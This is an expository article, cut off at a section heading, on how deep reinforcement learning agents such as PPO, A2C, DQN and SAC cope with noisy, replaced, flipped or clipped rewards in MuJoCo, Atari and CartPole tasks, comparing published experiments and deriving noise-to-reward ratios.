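# How much reward noise deep reinforcement learning agents tolerate in control tasks and games

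## Agents, test environments and kinds of reward damage

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a single number the agent receives after each action. Deep reinforcement learning adds neural networks, which let the agent work from complicated inputs such as the pixels of a video game. The reward is usually the agent's only information about what it should achieve, so a wrong reward gives it false information about the task.

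Wrong rewards are common outside the laboratory. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, cite robot sensors disturbed by temperature and lighting, and human instructors who give very different feedback. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add human trainers who sometimes give no reward. To test how much of this an agent can tolerate, researchers take a task with a known correct reward, deliberately damage the reward, and compare the resulting agent with one that learned from clean rewards.

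### The learning loop

A reinforcement learning agent playing Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, receives a state at each time step (here the last four screen images), chooses an action such as moving its paddle up, and gets back a reward and the next state. According to *Faster Deep Q-learning using Neural Episodic Control* (2018), the reward is +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses it and 0 at every other step, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. In Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, each step is a single line of code that takes an action and returns an observation and a reward, as shown in the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide. An experimenter can change that reward before the learning code reads it, without changing the game. The true reward is the one the game produces, and the observed reward is the one that reaches the learning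 code, whether damaged or intact.

The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of rewards from the current step to the end of the episode (here one game). Most agents discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Suppose the agent in Pong hits the ball and the opponent misses it 20 steps later. With γ = 0.99, that point adds 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, to the return of the step on which the agent hit the ball. The rewards in between are all 0, so the agent has to learn from many rallies which of its movements mattered. Pong's delays are relatively short. In other games, feedback on an action may take thousands of steps to arrive, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) warn in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

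### How four agents use a reward

Four algorithms recur in the experiments on damaged rewards. All four estimate values, meaning expected returns, and use these estimates to learn without waiting as long for distant rewards. The simplest way to do this is with a bootstrapped target, which adds one observed reward to the agent's current estimate of the next state's value. The algorithms differ more in how long they keep their data.

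**DQN** (deep Q-network) learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the return after action a in state s, and it mostly plays the action with the highest Q. It stores every step in a replay buffer, which held the latest million frames in the 2013 version. For each update it draws 32 stored steps at random and moves Q(s, a) towards the bootstrapped target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions available there. A later version computes the targets with a copy of the network that stays frozen for a fixed number of steps, which keeps instabilities from spreading quickly, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Because DQN reuses stored steps, an error in one observed reward can affect many updates.

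**A2C** (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy, which gives a probability for each action, alongside a value function V(s). It is the synchronous version of A3C, which Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. After a short run of k steps the agent computes an advantage, the amount by which things went better than V predicted:

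A = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + … + γ^{k−1} r_{t+k−1} + γ^k V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

A2C raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. The V(s_{t+k}) term means that its target is also bootstrapped, but the target includes several observed rewards. A2C has no replay buffer. It runs several copies of the game in parallel to get varied data, and discards the data after each update.

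**PPO** (proximal policy optimization), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), also learns a policy and a value function from fresh data, but makes several passes over each batch before discarding it. Repeated passes could change the policy too much, so PPO clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. This clipping is separate from the reward clipping discussed below. PPO has no replay buffer. It does use V to bootstrap its advantages, but Romoff and colleagues note that it typically works with long stretches of play, in which the advantages depend mostly on observed rewards and V mainly serves as a baseline that reduces variance.

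**SAC** (soft actor-critic) suits tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the torques on a robot's joints. In *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues train the agent to maximise reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how randomly it chooses actions. SAC uses a replay buffer and bootstrapped targets. It also trains two Q-functions. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that these counter overestimation bias, the upward error that comes from taking a maximum over noisy value estimates. Halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling α, so damage that shrinks rewards makes the agent act more randomly unless α adapts during training, as it does in the version in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018).

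### The test environments

The same amount of noise can have little effect on learning in one environment and severely harm it in another, depending largely on how often the true reward arrives and how large it is.

CartPole is the smallest of the usual tasks. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, it receives a reward of +1 for every step, including the last. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart runs off the edge, or at a cap of 200 or 500 steps depending on the version. Every true reward is identical, so a good action differs from a bad one only in how many more rewards follow. Pendulum, in which the agent holds a frictionless pendulum upright, also gives a reward at every step, but the reward varies continuously between −16.28 and 0, and values closer to zero indicate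 better performance.

MuJoCo is a physics simulator for robot locomotion and similar control problems. Its best-known task here is HalfCheetah, in which a two-dimensional running robot earns reward for moving forward and loses a little for motor effort. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, according to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page, so the average reward per step is the episode total divided by 1,000. In tests by Romoff and colleagues, random actions earned −272 per episode, or about −0.27 a step, and PPO with clean rewards reached 1,392, or about 1.4 a step. Noise of constant size is therefore much larger relative to the average reward early in training, when that average is still small, than once the robot runs well.

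In Atari games, the reward is the change in the game score, which is zero on most steps. Scores also differ widely in scale between games, with random play earning 1.7 points per episode in Breakout and 337 in Beam Rider. To train one agent design on all the games with the same settings, Mnih and colleagues in 2013 changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. Later Atari agents commonly do something similar.

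When rewards are rare, noise on the steps without reward can add up to as much as the reward itself. If every reward in the earlier Pong rally gets a normally distributed random error with standard deviation σ = 0.2, the return includes the errors from all 21 steps, from the hit to the point. Their discounted sum has a standard deviation of about 0.83, while the point, worth 1 before discounting, contributes 0.82. A single rally is then very weak evidence of whether the hit was a good idea, so the agent needs many of them.

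### Kinds of damage

The table lists the common ways to turn a true reward r into an observed reward r̃. The last column gives the expected value of r̃ for a given event.

| Damage | Observed reward r̃ | Average of r̃ |
|---|---|---|
| Added Gaussian noise | r + ψ, with ψ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ | r |
| Random replacement | a uniform random number between −1 and 1 with probability ε, otherwise r | (1 − ε) r |
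| Sign flip | −r with probability p, otherwise r | (1 − 2p) r |
| Confusion matrix | R_k with probability c_jk when the true reward is R_j | the sum of c_jk R_k over all k |
| Reward dropout | 0 with probability ε, otherwise r | (1 − ε) r |
| Reward clipping | r cut to the range −1 to 1, or replaced by its sign | the clipped value |

The formulas for Gaussian noise, replacement and dropout come from Romoff and colleagues, and the confusion matrix comes from Wang and colleagues. Each row of the matrix stands for a true reward value and each column for a reported one, and each entry is the probability that the row's value is reported as the column's. With two possible rewards, a matrix with 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere misreports each reward one time in five. A sign flip is the special case in which the two values are +1 and −1. Wang and colleagues set the amount of damage with a noise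 weight ω in the formula C = (1 − ω) I + ω N, where C is the confusion matrix, I is the identity matrix (every reward correct) and N is a matrix of pure errors. Other papers define ω differently, so the same value of ω can mean different amounts of damage.

More data reduces the effect of a reward error only if the error averages out, as Gaussian noise does. The mean of n observations of the same reward has a standard error of σ/√n, so at σ = 0.2, averaging a hundred observations gives the reward to within about 0.02. This can take a long time, because an agent that learns from screen images rarely sees exactly the same state twice and has to average across similar ones.

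Dropout multiplies the expected reward by 1 − ε everywhere. Romoff and colleagues point out that this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, even though the observed reward no longer averages to r. The same reasoning applies to random replacement if the replacements average zero, and to sign flips if p is below 0.5. At p = 0.5 the observed reward carries no information about the sign, and above 0.5 the agent learns to do the opposite of the task.

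Confusion matrices can shift rewards as well as shrink them, which can do more harm. Suppose a game gives a reward of 0 or 1 at each step, and each value is misreported as the other 10% of the time. A true 0 then averages 0.1 and a true 1 averages 0.9. If the agent scores once in a hundred steps, the 99 steps without a score yield an average total of 9.9 in false reward, while the scoring step yields 0.9. An agent that can prolong the game may learn to do so for the false reward, whether or not it ever scores. If every episode had the same length, the extra 0.1 per step would not favour any policy, so the harm depends on the task as well as the matrix.

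Clipping is deterministic: it always turns rewards of 10 and 100 points into 1, so the agent cannot tell the two targets apart however often it hits them. Repetition does not remove other fixed errors either. *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization* (2026) tests both random and fixed errors. One test redraws Gaussian noise at every reward query, while the other adds the same extra reward around one point in the action space at every query. More samples help the agent overcome the Gaussian noise, but only make it more certain of the fixed error.

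### Scoring on the true reward

Agents in these experiments train on the observed reward but are scored on the true reward. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues likewise clipped rewards only during training and evaluated agents on the unmodified games. Without this separation, damage to the reward would change the score directly. For example, dropout with ε = 0.5 would halve an agent's apparent score even if its play had not changed.

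True scores still sit on a different scale in each game. A common measure for comparisons is the retained score, the share of the agent's clean advantage over random play that survives the noise:

retained score = (score with noise − random-play score) / (clean score − random-play score)

Romoff and colleagues trained A2C on Breakout and obtained scores of 252.2 with clean rewards and 114.1 with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.2. Random play scored 1.7, so the agent trained with noise kept (114.1 − 1.7) / (252.2 − 1.7), or about 45%, of the clean agent's improvement over random play. These scores are averages over all of training, so the 55% loss reflects both slower learning and any decline in the final quality of play.

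Subtracting the random-play score makes almost no difference in Breakout, where random play scores close to zero, but it is essential in Pong, where scores can be negative. The same agent scored 9.95 in Pong with clean rewards and −14.6 at σ = 0.2, and the plain ratio of those scores is a meaningless −147%. With the random-play score of −20.7 subtracted from both, the agent retained about 20% of its clean-reward performance.

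Schulman and colleagues used a similar scale in 2017, with random play at 0 and the best result at 1. One variant of their algorithm scored −0.39 because it did far worse than random on HalfCheetah. Retained scores can likewise fall below zero, and they can exceed 100% when an agent does better with noise than without. They are least reliable where the agent trained without noise barely beats random play, because the denominator is then small and ordinary variation between training runs can change the result greatly.

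## Zero-mean noise added to every reward

Gaussian noise with mean zero leaves the average reward unchanged, so an agent with enough data can in principle average it away. Two studies report very different effects of this noise on PPO in HalfCheetah. Romoff and colleagues found that noise with σ = 0.4 prevented almost all of PPO's learning. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025), PPO lost about 6% of its score under noise with σ = 2. Most of the difference probably arises because the two groups appear to have added their noise to rewards of very different sizes.

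### PPO on four simulated robots

Romoff and colleagues trained PPO on the MuJoCo tasks HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Reacher. Hopper, a one-legged robot, and Walker2d, a two-legged one, earn reward for moving forward, and their episodes end early if they fall. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that loses reward for motor effort and for the distance between its tip and a target, so its scores are negative and the best possible score is close to zero.

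The experimenters added fresh Gaussian noise to the reward at every step. They trained ten agents per noise level, each with a different seed, for one million steps. The table shows the average true return over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Task | Random actions | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 | Retained at σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −272 | 1,392 | 977 | 339 | 122 | −131 | 8% |
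| Walker2d | 2 | 2,341 | 1,412 | 678 | 393 | 400 | 17% |
| Reacher | −43.1 | −6.5 | −17.3 | −22.4 | −26.3 | −29.1 | 38% |
| Hopper | 17 | 1,855 | 1,690 | 1,171 | 1,420 | 844 | 45% |

By σ = 0.2, agents in HalfCheetah and Walker2d had lost well over half of their improvement over random actions. Agents in Hopper held up much better, and even scored higher at σ = 0.3 than at σ = 0.2, although the extra noise is unlikely to have helped. With ten seeds per average, small differences between neighbouring cells could easily be chance, but the overall decline is far too large and consistent for that.

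### A2C on six Atari games

The Atari experiments used A2C, three seeds per noise level and ten million training steps. The scores are again averages over all of training.

| Game | Random play | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.4 | Retained at σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.7 | 10.0 | 0.1 | −14.6 | −20.5 | −20.5 | 1% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 252 | 223 | 114 | 27.5 | 6.9 | 2% |
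| Beam Rider | 337 | 2,152 | 1,555 | 417 | 398 | 391 | 3% |
| Q\*bert | 164 | 4,540 | 3,344 | 1,584 | 609 | 413 | 6% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 1,381 | 619 | 786 | 297 | 163 | 7% |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 630 | 543 | 421 | 301 | 218 | 15% |

Averaged over the six games, the agents retained about 70% of their improvement over random play at σ = 0.1, 35% at σ = 0.2, 12% at σ = 0.3 and 6% at σ = 0.4. The decline was abrupt in some games, such as Beam Rider, where agents kept 67% at σ = 0.1 and only 4% at σ = 0.2. It was more gradual in Space Invaders.

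These values of σ almost certainly refer to clipped rewards. Romoff and colleagues took their Atari settings from Baselines, OpenAI's library of reference implementations. According to *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), Baselines replaces each Atari reward with its sign, so every reward is −1, 0 or 1. The scores also suggest that Romoff and colleagues added the noise after clipping. Changing the colour of one cube in Q\*bert earns 25 points, so noise of 0.4 would be trivial next to the unclipped reward. If they had added the noise before clipping, even σ = 0.1 would have turned nearly every zero reward into a random +1 or −1, and the agents could hardly have kept 70% of their improvement.

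### Random replacement

Romoff and colleagues also tried randomly replacing rewards with false ones between −1 and 1. On HalfCheetah, PPO scored 293 at ε = 0.1, 55 at ε = 0.2, −164 at ε = 0.3 and −432 at ε = 0.4. The last score is worse than the −272 that random actions earn, probably because noisy updates pushed the policy towards large motor torques, which reduce the reward without moving the robot forward.

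Replacement looks very different from Gaussian noise, since it leaves most rewards untouched and badly damages the rest. But the two did similar harm when their variances were similar. A uniform number between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3, so on a step whose true reward is close to zero, replacement adds noise with a variance of about ε/3. For ε = 0.1 this gives a standard deviation of 0.18, close to Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2. The scores under these two conditions were:

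| Task | Replacement, ε = 0.1 | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 293 | 339 |
| Walker2d | 720 | 678 |
| Reacher | −21.7 | −22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,580 | 1,171 |
| Pong | −13.9 | −14.6 |
| Breakout | 149 | 114 |
| Beam Rider | 402 | 417 |
| Q\*bert | 1,779 | 1,584 |
| Seaquest | 463 | 786 |
| Space Invaders | 452 | 421 |

Only Hopper and Seaquest differ by much, and they differ in opposite directions. The similarity elsewhere makes sense because the agent learns from sums and averages of many rewards, and the sum of many independent errors depends mainly on their mean and variance, and much less on whether they are frequent and small or rare and large. At higher ε, replacement also removes a substantial share of the true rewards. This may be why Breakout agents scored only 12.8 at ε = 0.3, where the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, but 27.5 under Gaussian noise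 at σ = 0.3.

### Learning to predict the reward

Romoff and colleagues propose using a reward estimator to counter the noise. This is a separate neural network R̂ that learns to predict the reward from the state, the action and the next state. It trains on the observed reward r̃ by minimising the squared error (r̃ − R̂(s, a, s′))². Since the noise averages to zero, the best possible prediction is the true reward. The agent then uses R̂ in place of r̃ in its training targets.

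The benefit is easiest to calculate for an agent that keeps a table of rewards instead of a network. Suppose the agent has seen the same transition N times and uses the average observed reward as its estimate. Let G = r̃ + γV(s′) be the ordinary bootstrapped target and Ĝ = R̂ + γV(s′) the target with the estimate. The formula that Romoff and colleagues derive for the difference in variance can be rearranged as:

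var[Ĝ] − var[G] = −(1 − 1/N) (var[r̃] + 2 cov[r̃, γV(s′)])

The covariance term is positive if high rewards tend to accompany valuable next states, and zero if they are unrelated. In both cases, the estimate reduces the variance once N exceeds 1. At σ = 0.4, for example, the noise adds 0.16 to the variance of an ordinary target. With the estimate, it adds only 0.0016 after 100 observations of the same transition.

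The second network, the reward estimator, helps even though the value function V also averages over noisy targets. One difference is that the true reward for a given transition stays the same throughout training, so the estimator can keep improving its prediction, whereas the correct value of a state changes whenever the policy changes, which makes old estimates out of date.

Romoff and colleagues first tested the idea on a chain of five states in which each reward arrived with probability 0.5. The estimator gave more accurate values over the first 100 episodes, even at high learning rates. It also helped most of the deep agents:

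| Task | Clean, plain agent | Clean, with estimator | σ = 0.4, plain agent | σ = 0.4, with estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,392 | 1,245 | −131 | 563 |
| Walker2d | 2,341 | 2,456 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | −6.5 | −7.1 | −29.1 | −25.7 |
| Hopper | 1,855 | 1,832 | 844 | 1,580 |
| Pong | 10.0 | 9.9 | −20.5 | −20.3 |
| Breakout | 252 | 271 | 6.9 | 210 |
| Beam Rider | 2,152 | 2,640 | 391 | 672 |
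| Q\*bert | 4,540 | 4,639 | 413 | 2,905 |
| Seaquest | 1,381 | 993 | 163 | 321 |
| Space Invaders | 630 | 580 | 218 | 474 |

In Breakout at σ = 0.4, the agent with the estimator kept most of its clean score, while the plain agent learned almost nothing. The noisy rewards therefore still contained information about the task that plain A2C failed to extract in ten million steps. In Pong, the estimator made no difference at σ = 0.4, perhaps because points are so rare that the network had few examples of scoring frames to learn from.

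Romoff and colleagues also trained agents that predicted the reward as an extra task but still used the observed reward in their targets. Those agents scored 10.9 in Breakout and −150 on HalfCheetah at σ = 0.4, about as badly as the plain agents. Predicting rewards did not help much by itself, so the improvement came from keeping the noisy reward out of the target.

When rewards are clean, the estimator lowers the average score because the agent replaces a correct reward with an imperfect prediction. HalfCheetah agents lost about 11% of their score, and Seaquest agents lost 28%. Compared with the better of the two ordinary agents on each task, the average loss was about 8% on MuJoCo and 9% on Atari. Scores improved on some tasks, but the higher score in Beam Rider comes from only three seeds, so it is weak evidence that the estimator helps there.

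The network that estimates rewards may also need to see the agent's action as well as the state. When it saw only the state, HalfCheetah scores without reward noise fell to 174, and Reacher agents scored −99.9, far worse than random actions. Both tasks penalize motor effort, which the network cannot work out without seeing the action. In Atari games the state alone was enough. Poor early predictions occasionally made training diverge, so Romoff and colleagues began with the observed reward and shifted gradually to the estimate over the first fifth of training.

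Lower variance also does not guarantee accuracy. In a separate measurement with trained policies, the estimator reduced the variance of the targets by an average of 60% under Gaussian noise and 77% under random replacement. But in Reacher without noise, it cut the variance from 4.9 to 0.02, so it must also remove real differences between rewards.

### PPO under noise five times larger

Chen and colleagues repeated the Gaussian test on the same four robots with σ between 1 and 2. They trained PPO for two million steps with 20 seeds per noise level, mainly as a baseline for their own method of correcting rewards. The table gives plain PPO's scores with standard errors.

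| Task | Clean | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,621 | 3,097 ± 253 | 2,660 ± 256 | 2,453 ± 217 |
| Walker2d | 2,222 | 2,117 ± 109 | 2,097 ± 169 | 1,933 ± 158 |
| Hopper | 2,123 | 2,702 ± 81 | 2,717 ± 110 | 2,679 ± 127 |
| Reacher | −4.9 | −9.2 ± 0.3 | −10.9 ± 0.7 | −10.3 ± 0.5 |

On HalfCheetah, scores with clean rewards and with noise of σ = 2 differ by less than one standard error, so there is no real sign of harm. Walker2d scores may have declined a little, and Hopper scored higher with noise than without. Only Reacher clearly got worse. Its losses were about twice as large as with clean rewards, and the standard errors are small enough to rule out chance.

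The studies differ even more on random replacement, where both groups used the same rule and the same range of −1 to 1. With 40% of rewards replaced, PPO on HalfCheetah scored −432 in Romoff and colleagues' experiment and 2,928 in Chen and colleagues'. Longer training and different PPO code could explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain why PPO did worse than random in one study and showed no visible damage in the other.

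Romoff's reward estimator also helped little in the newer experiments. At σ = 2 it scored 2,821 ± 194 on HalfCheetah against 2,453 ± 217 for plain PPO, a difference that could easily be chance. On Reacher it did worse than plain PPO at every noise level, scoring −23.0 against −9.2 at σ = 1. Since the estimator rescued a failing agent in the earlier study, its small benefit in the newer ones suggests that their noise was effectively much weaker.

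### Converting the noise to a common scale

Whether a noise level of σ = 0.4 is large depends on the size of the reward. The noise-to-reward ratio is σ divided by the root-mean-square reward per step, which is the square root of the average squared reward. At a ratio of 1, the error in a typical reward is about as large as the reward itself. Neither paper states the size of the rewards its agents received, but Romoff and colleagues published enough measurements to estimate it.

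The estimate comes from their dropout experiment, in which a reward becomes zero with probability ε. When that happens the error is the whole reward r, and otherwise the error is zero. The mean squared error is therefore:

mean squared error = ε × (average of r²)

Romoff and colleagues measured an error of 0.003 for HalfCheetah at ε = 0.6. Dividing by 0.6 gives an average squared reward of 0.005, whose square root is about 0.07. At ε = 0.9, where the error was 0.002, the same calculation gives about 0.05. These figures are rough because the published errors have only three decimal places, but all five dropout levels give values between 0.05 and 0.07.

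Rewards of 0.05 to 0.07 are much too small to be the raw rewards, which average about 1.4 per step for the clean agent, at least 20 times as much. The code must have scaled the rewards down before the agent saw them. It did not scale down the noise. In the matching measurements for Gaussian noise, the mean squared error was exactly σ², at 0.010 for σ = 0.1 and 0.160 for σ = 0.4. Noise of 0.4 was therefore about six to eight times as large as the rewards the agent saw.

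The software probably explains this. Romoff and colleagues took their PPO from ikostrikov's *pytorch-a2c-ppo-acktr-gail* (2017), a set of implementations modelled on Baselines, with the same hyperparameters. In robot tasks, Baselines keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards and divides each reward by the standard deviation of that sum, according to the ICLR Blog Track. The later library Stable-Baselines3 normalises rewards in the same way. At each step, its code multiplies the old sum by γ and adds the new reward, then resets the sum to zero at the end of an episode.

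This procedure produces rewards of about 0.05 to 0.07. Suppose a robot earns the same reward c at each of 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the running sum starts at c and climbs towards 100c, and its standard deviation over the episode is about 20c. Dividing c by 20c gives 0.05, whatever the value of c. Real rewards vary from step to step, so they need not match this range exactly.

The same dropout measurements give approximate ratios for the other robots:

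| Task | RMS reward per step | Ratio at σ = 0.1 | Retained score | Ratio at σ = 0.4 | Retained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.07 | 1.4–2.1 | 75% | 6–8 | 8% |
| Walker2d | 0.11–0.13 | 0.8–0.9 | 60% | 3.1–3.7 | 17% |
| Hopper | 0.14–0.15 | 0.7 | 91% | 2.7–3.0 | 45% |
| Reacher | 0.17–0.18 | 0.6 | 71% | 2.2–2.4 | 38% |

At σ = 0.4, the tasks with the highest noise-to-reward ratios lost the most, except for Hopper and Reacher, which were close. HalfCheetah received more noise relative to the size of its rewards, so it may be no more sensitive to noise than the other tasks.

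Chen and colleagues, by contrast, appear to have used raw rewards. Their PPO came from Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library, and they don't list reward normalisation among its settings. Their clean HalfCheetah score of 2,621 over 1,000 steps averages about 2.6 per step. The root-mean-square reward is never smaller than the average, so σ = 2 gives a noise-to-reward ratio of at most 0.8 for a trained agent, which is below the ratio for the weakest noise Romoff and colleagues used on HalfCheetah. Hopper and Walker2d episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so their clean agents averaged at least 2.1 and 2.2 per step, and σ = 2 gives ratios below 1.

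Another experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this reading. They repeated random replacement but drew the false rewards from the full range possible in each task instead of from −1 to 1. With 40% of rewards replaced, the change lowered HalfCheetah scores from 2,928 to 1,511 and Reacher scores from −9.0 to −44.5, about the level of random actions. The task, the code and the share of replaced rewards were the same in both versions, so the larger errors must have caused the difference.

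The conversion also explains the conflicting results on replacing rewards with random numbers. On raw HalfCheetah rewards of 2.6, replacing 40% with numbers between −1 and 1 leaves an average of about 1.6 per step and a standard deviation of about 1.3. On normalised rewards of 0.06, the same replacement leaves an average of 0.036 and a standard deviation of about 0.37, ten times the average.

All of this is an inference from published numbers and software documentation. The ratio is also higher early in training, before the robot runs well, but Chen and colleagues' agents evidently got through this stage.

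The ratio doesn't explain everything, either. Reacher episodes last 50 steps, so a clean score of −4.9 is about −0.1 per step, and σ = 2 gives a ratio of up to 20. At that ratio, scores on Reacher should have collapsed, but Chen and colleagues' agents retained about 86% of their improvement over Romoff's score for random actions. This may be partly because random actions in Reacher are penalized heavily, at about −0.86 per step. An agent can learn to stop wasting motor effort while the penalties are still large, and it struggles only with the final improvements in accuracy, when the penalties become tiny compared with the noise. That would fit the scores, which got stuck near −10 instead of reaching −5.

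Chen and colleagues also trained for twice as long as Romoff and colleagues and collected about twice as many steps (4,000) before each update, which gave the agent more data over which to average the noise. This could help explain why Walker2d retained 87% in their experiments and 60% in the older ones at similar ratios.

### Why rare rewards are more fragile

Atari agents lost more performance than the ratio alone would suggest. If a game gives a clipped reward of 1 once every 50 steps, the root-mean-square reward is √(1/50), or 0.14, about the same as for Hopper. But at σ = 0.4, Hopper agents retained 45% of their improvement, while Atari agents retained no more than 15% in any game. The comparison is imperfect because the algorithms differ and the Atari scores include the early part of training, but rare rewards create a separate problem.

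As in the earlier Pong rally, noise on the steps without reward adds up in the return. For independent errors the variances add. A reward t steps in the future has weight γ^t, so its error contributes γ^(2t) σ² to the variance. Over a long episode, the total is:

variance of the noise in the return = σ² (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ² / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99, the variance of the noise in the return is about 50σ², so its standard deviation is about 7σ, which is 0.7 at σ = 0.1 and 2.8 at σ = 0.4. By comparison, one extra point adds at most 1 to the return.

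Most actions affect the score even less than that, because they only change the chance of a point. If a better paddle movement raises the chance of scoring by ten percentage points, it adds at most 0.1 to the expected return. An agent would need about 200 samples to measure the average return to within 0.05 at σ = 0.1, and about 3,200 at σ = 0.4, because the number grows with the square of σ. Training in these experiments stopped after ten million steps at every noise level.

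A running robot gets feedback sooner than a Pong agent. If a change in its gait makes it run faster, the next few rewards increase, so the agent can judge the change before much noise accumulates. Over five steps, the summed noise has a standard deviation of only about 2.2σ. A Pong agent has to wait until the rally ends, and noise accumulates throughout.

The start of training is especially difficult. Random play in Pong scores −20.7 on average, or about one point won for every 70 lost. The agent has to discover what produced those few points while noise adds a false reward at all the other steps. This may be why Pong agents at σ = 0.3 stayed at the level of random play throughout training instead of just learning more slowly.

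The 7σ figure applies to a full sampled return. A2C's bootstrapped targets contain only a few observed rewards, so they are less noisy. But A2C also learns its value function from noisy rewards, so bootstrapping cannot eliminate the noise.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have tested reward noise with more algorithms and tasks, mostly as a side test of some other method. Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained PPO on small control tasks, including CartPole and Pendulum, with several levels of Gaussian reward noise. They wanted to find out whether Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the shape of the function on each connection, need less data than standard networks. Noise made the results more variable but did not change the overall pattern of the comparison between the two network types. This gives little indication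 of how much performance either type lost.

Evidence on SAC is harder to interpret. *Reward Inflation* (2026), a study of gradually increasing reward scales, reports that SAC agents' performance declined on four MuJoCo tasks under combined reward, observation and action noise. The decline could come from any of the three.

*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested SAC with reward noise alone, but the noise had a mean of 1 instead of 0. SAC did worse on HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, and better on Hopper. In Hopper, an extra reward of 1 per step encourages the robot to stay upright longer. In HalfCheetah, every episode has the same length, so the extra reward favours no policy, but with γ = 0.99 it raises long-run values by up to 100, an offset the Q-functions have to learn. Either effect could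 matter more than the random part of the noise, so the results cannot show how well SAC tolerates zero-mean noise.

Robustness can also depend on the combination of algorithm and task. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) compared several actor-critic agents after replacing the reward with a time-averaged version plus Gaussian noise. A modified SAC called max-min entropy was the most robust agent on HalfCheetah but was fragile on Pusher, in which a robot arm moves an object to a target.

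Standard tools now make such tests easier to run. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks with built-in options for adding Gaussian or uniform noise to rewards, observations and actions. Even with shared software, the same σ can be negligible in one task and overwhelming in another, so experimenters need to report σ together with the size of the reward at the point where they add the noise.

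## Flipped rewards and confusion matrices

Unlike zero-mean Gaussian noise, flips change the average reward. When flips are rare, the agent still learns the right task, but from a weaker signal. If they are common enough, it learns to do the opposite of the task and gets better at this with more data.

### How flips change the average reward

Suppose a task has a high reward r₊ and a low reward r₋. The noise turns a true r₊ into r₋ with probability e₊, and a true r₋ into r₊ with probability e₋. The average observed rewards are:

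true reward r₊: (1 − e₊) r₊ + e₊ r₋

true reward r₋: (1 − e₋) r₋ + e₋ r₊

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap that remains between them:

gap = (1 − e₊ − e₋)(r₊ − r₋)

With e₊ = 0.3 and e₋ = 0.1, the average gap the agent observes between the high and low rewards is 60% of the true gap. When the two rates sum to 1, the gap vanishes and the observed rewards carry no information about the true ones. When they sum to more than 1, the low reward looks better on average than the high one.

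Flips also add a constant to every reward. Both lines above fit a single formula:

average of r̃ = κr + b, where κ = 1 − e₊ − e₋ and b = e₋r₊ + e₊r₋

Over an episode of T steps, the observed return therefore averages κ times the true return, plus bT. If the agent can influence the episode's length, a positive b rewards it for prolonging the episode and a negative b rewards it for ending the episode sooner.

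This can reverse the best policy even when κ is positive. In a game with rewards of +1 and −1, flip rates of e₊ = 0.3 and e₋ = 0.1 give κ = 0.6 and b = −0.2. An agent that earns +1 on 60% of its steps and −1 on the rest has a true average reward of 0.2 per step. It observes an average of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.08, so it would learn to quit even though its true average reward is positive. Equal flip rates avoid the problem when the rewards are +1 and −1, because b is then zero, but not when the rewards are 0 and 1, as in most Atari games after clipping, because b then equals e₋.

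In CartPole every true reward is +1. If noise flips it to −1 with probability p, the average reward per step is 1 − 2p. At p = 0.3 the average is 0.4, and keeping the pole up is still the best policy. At p = 0.5 it is 0, so all policies have the same expected return. At p = 0.7 it is −0.4, so the agent does better by dropping the pole early. Dropping it after 10 steps gives an expected total of −4, compared with −80 for balancing it for 200 steps.

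### CartPole and Pendulum with flipped rewards

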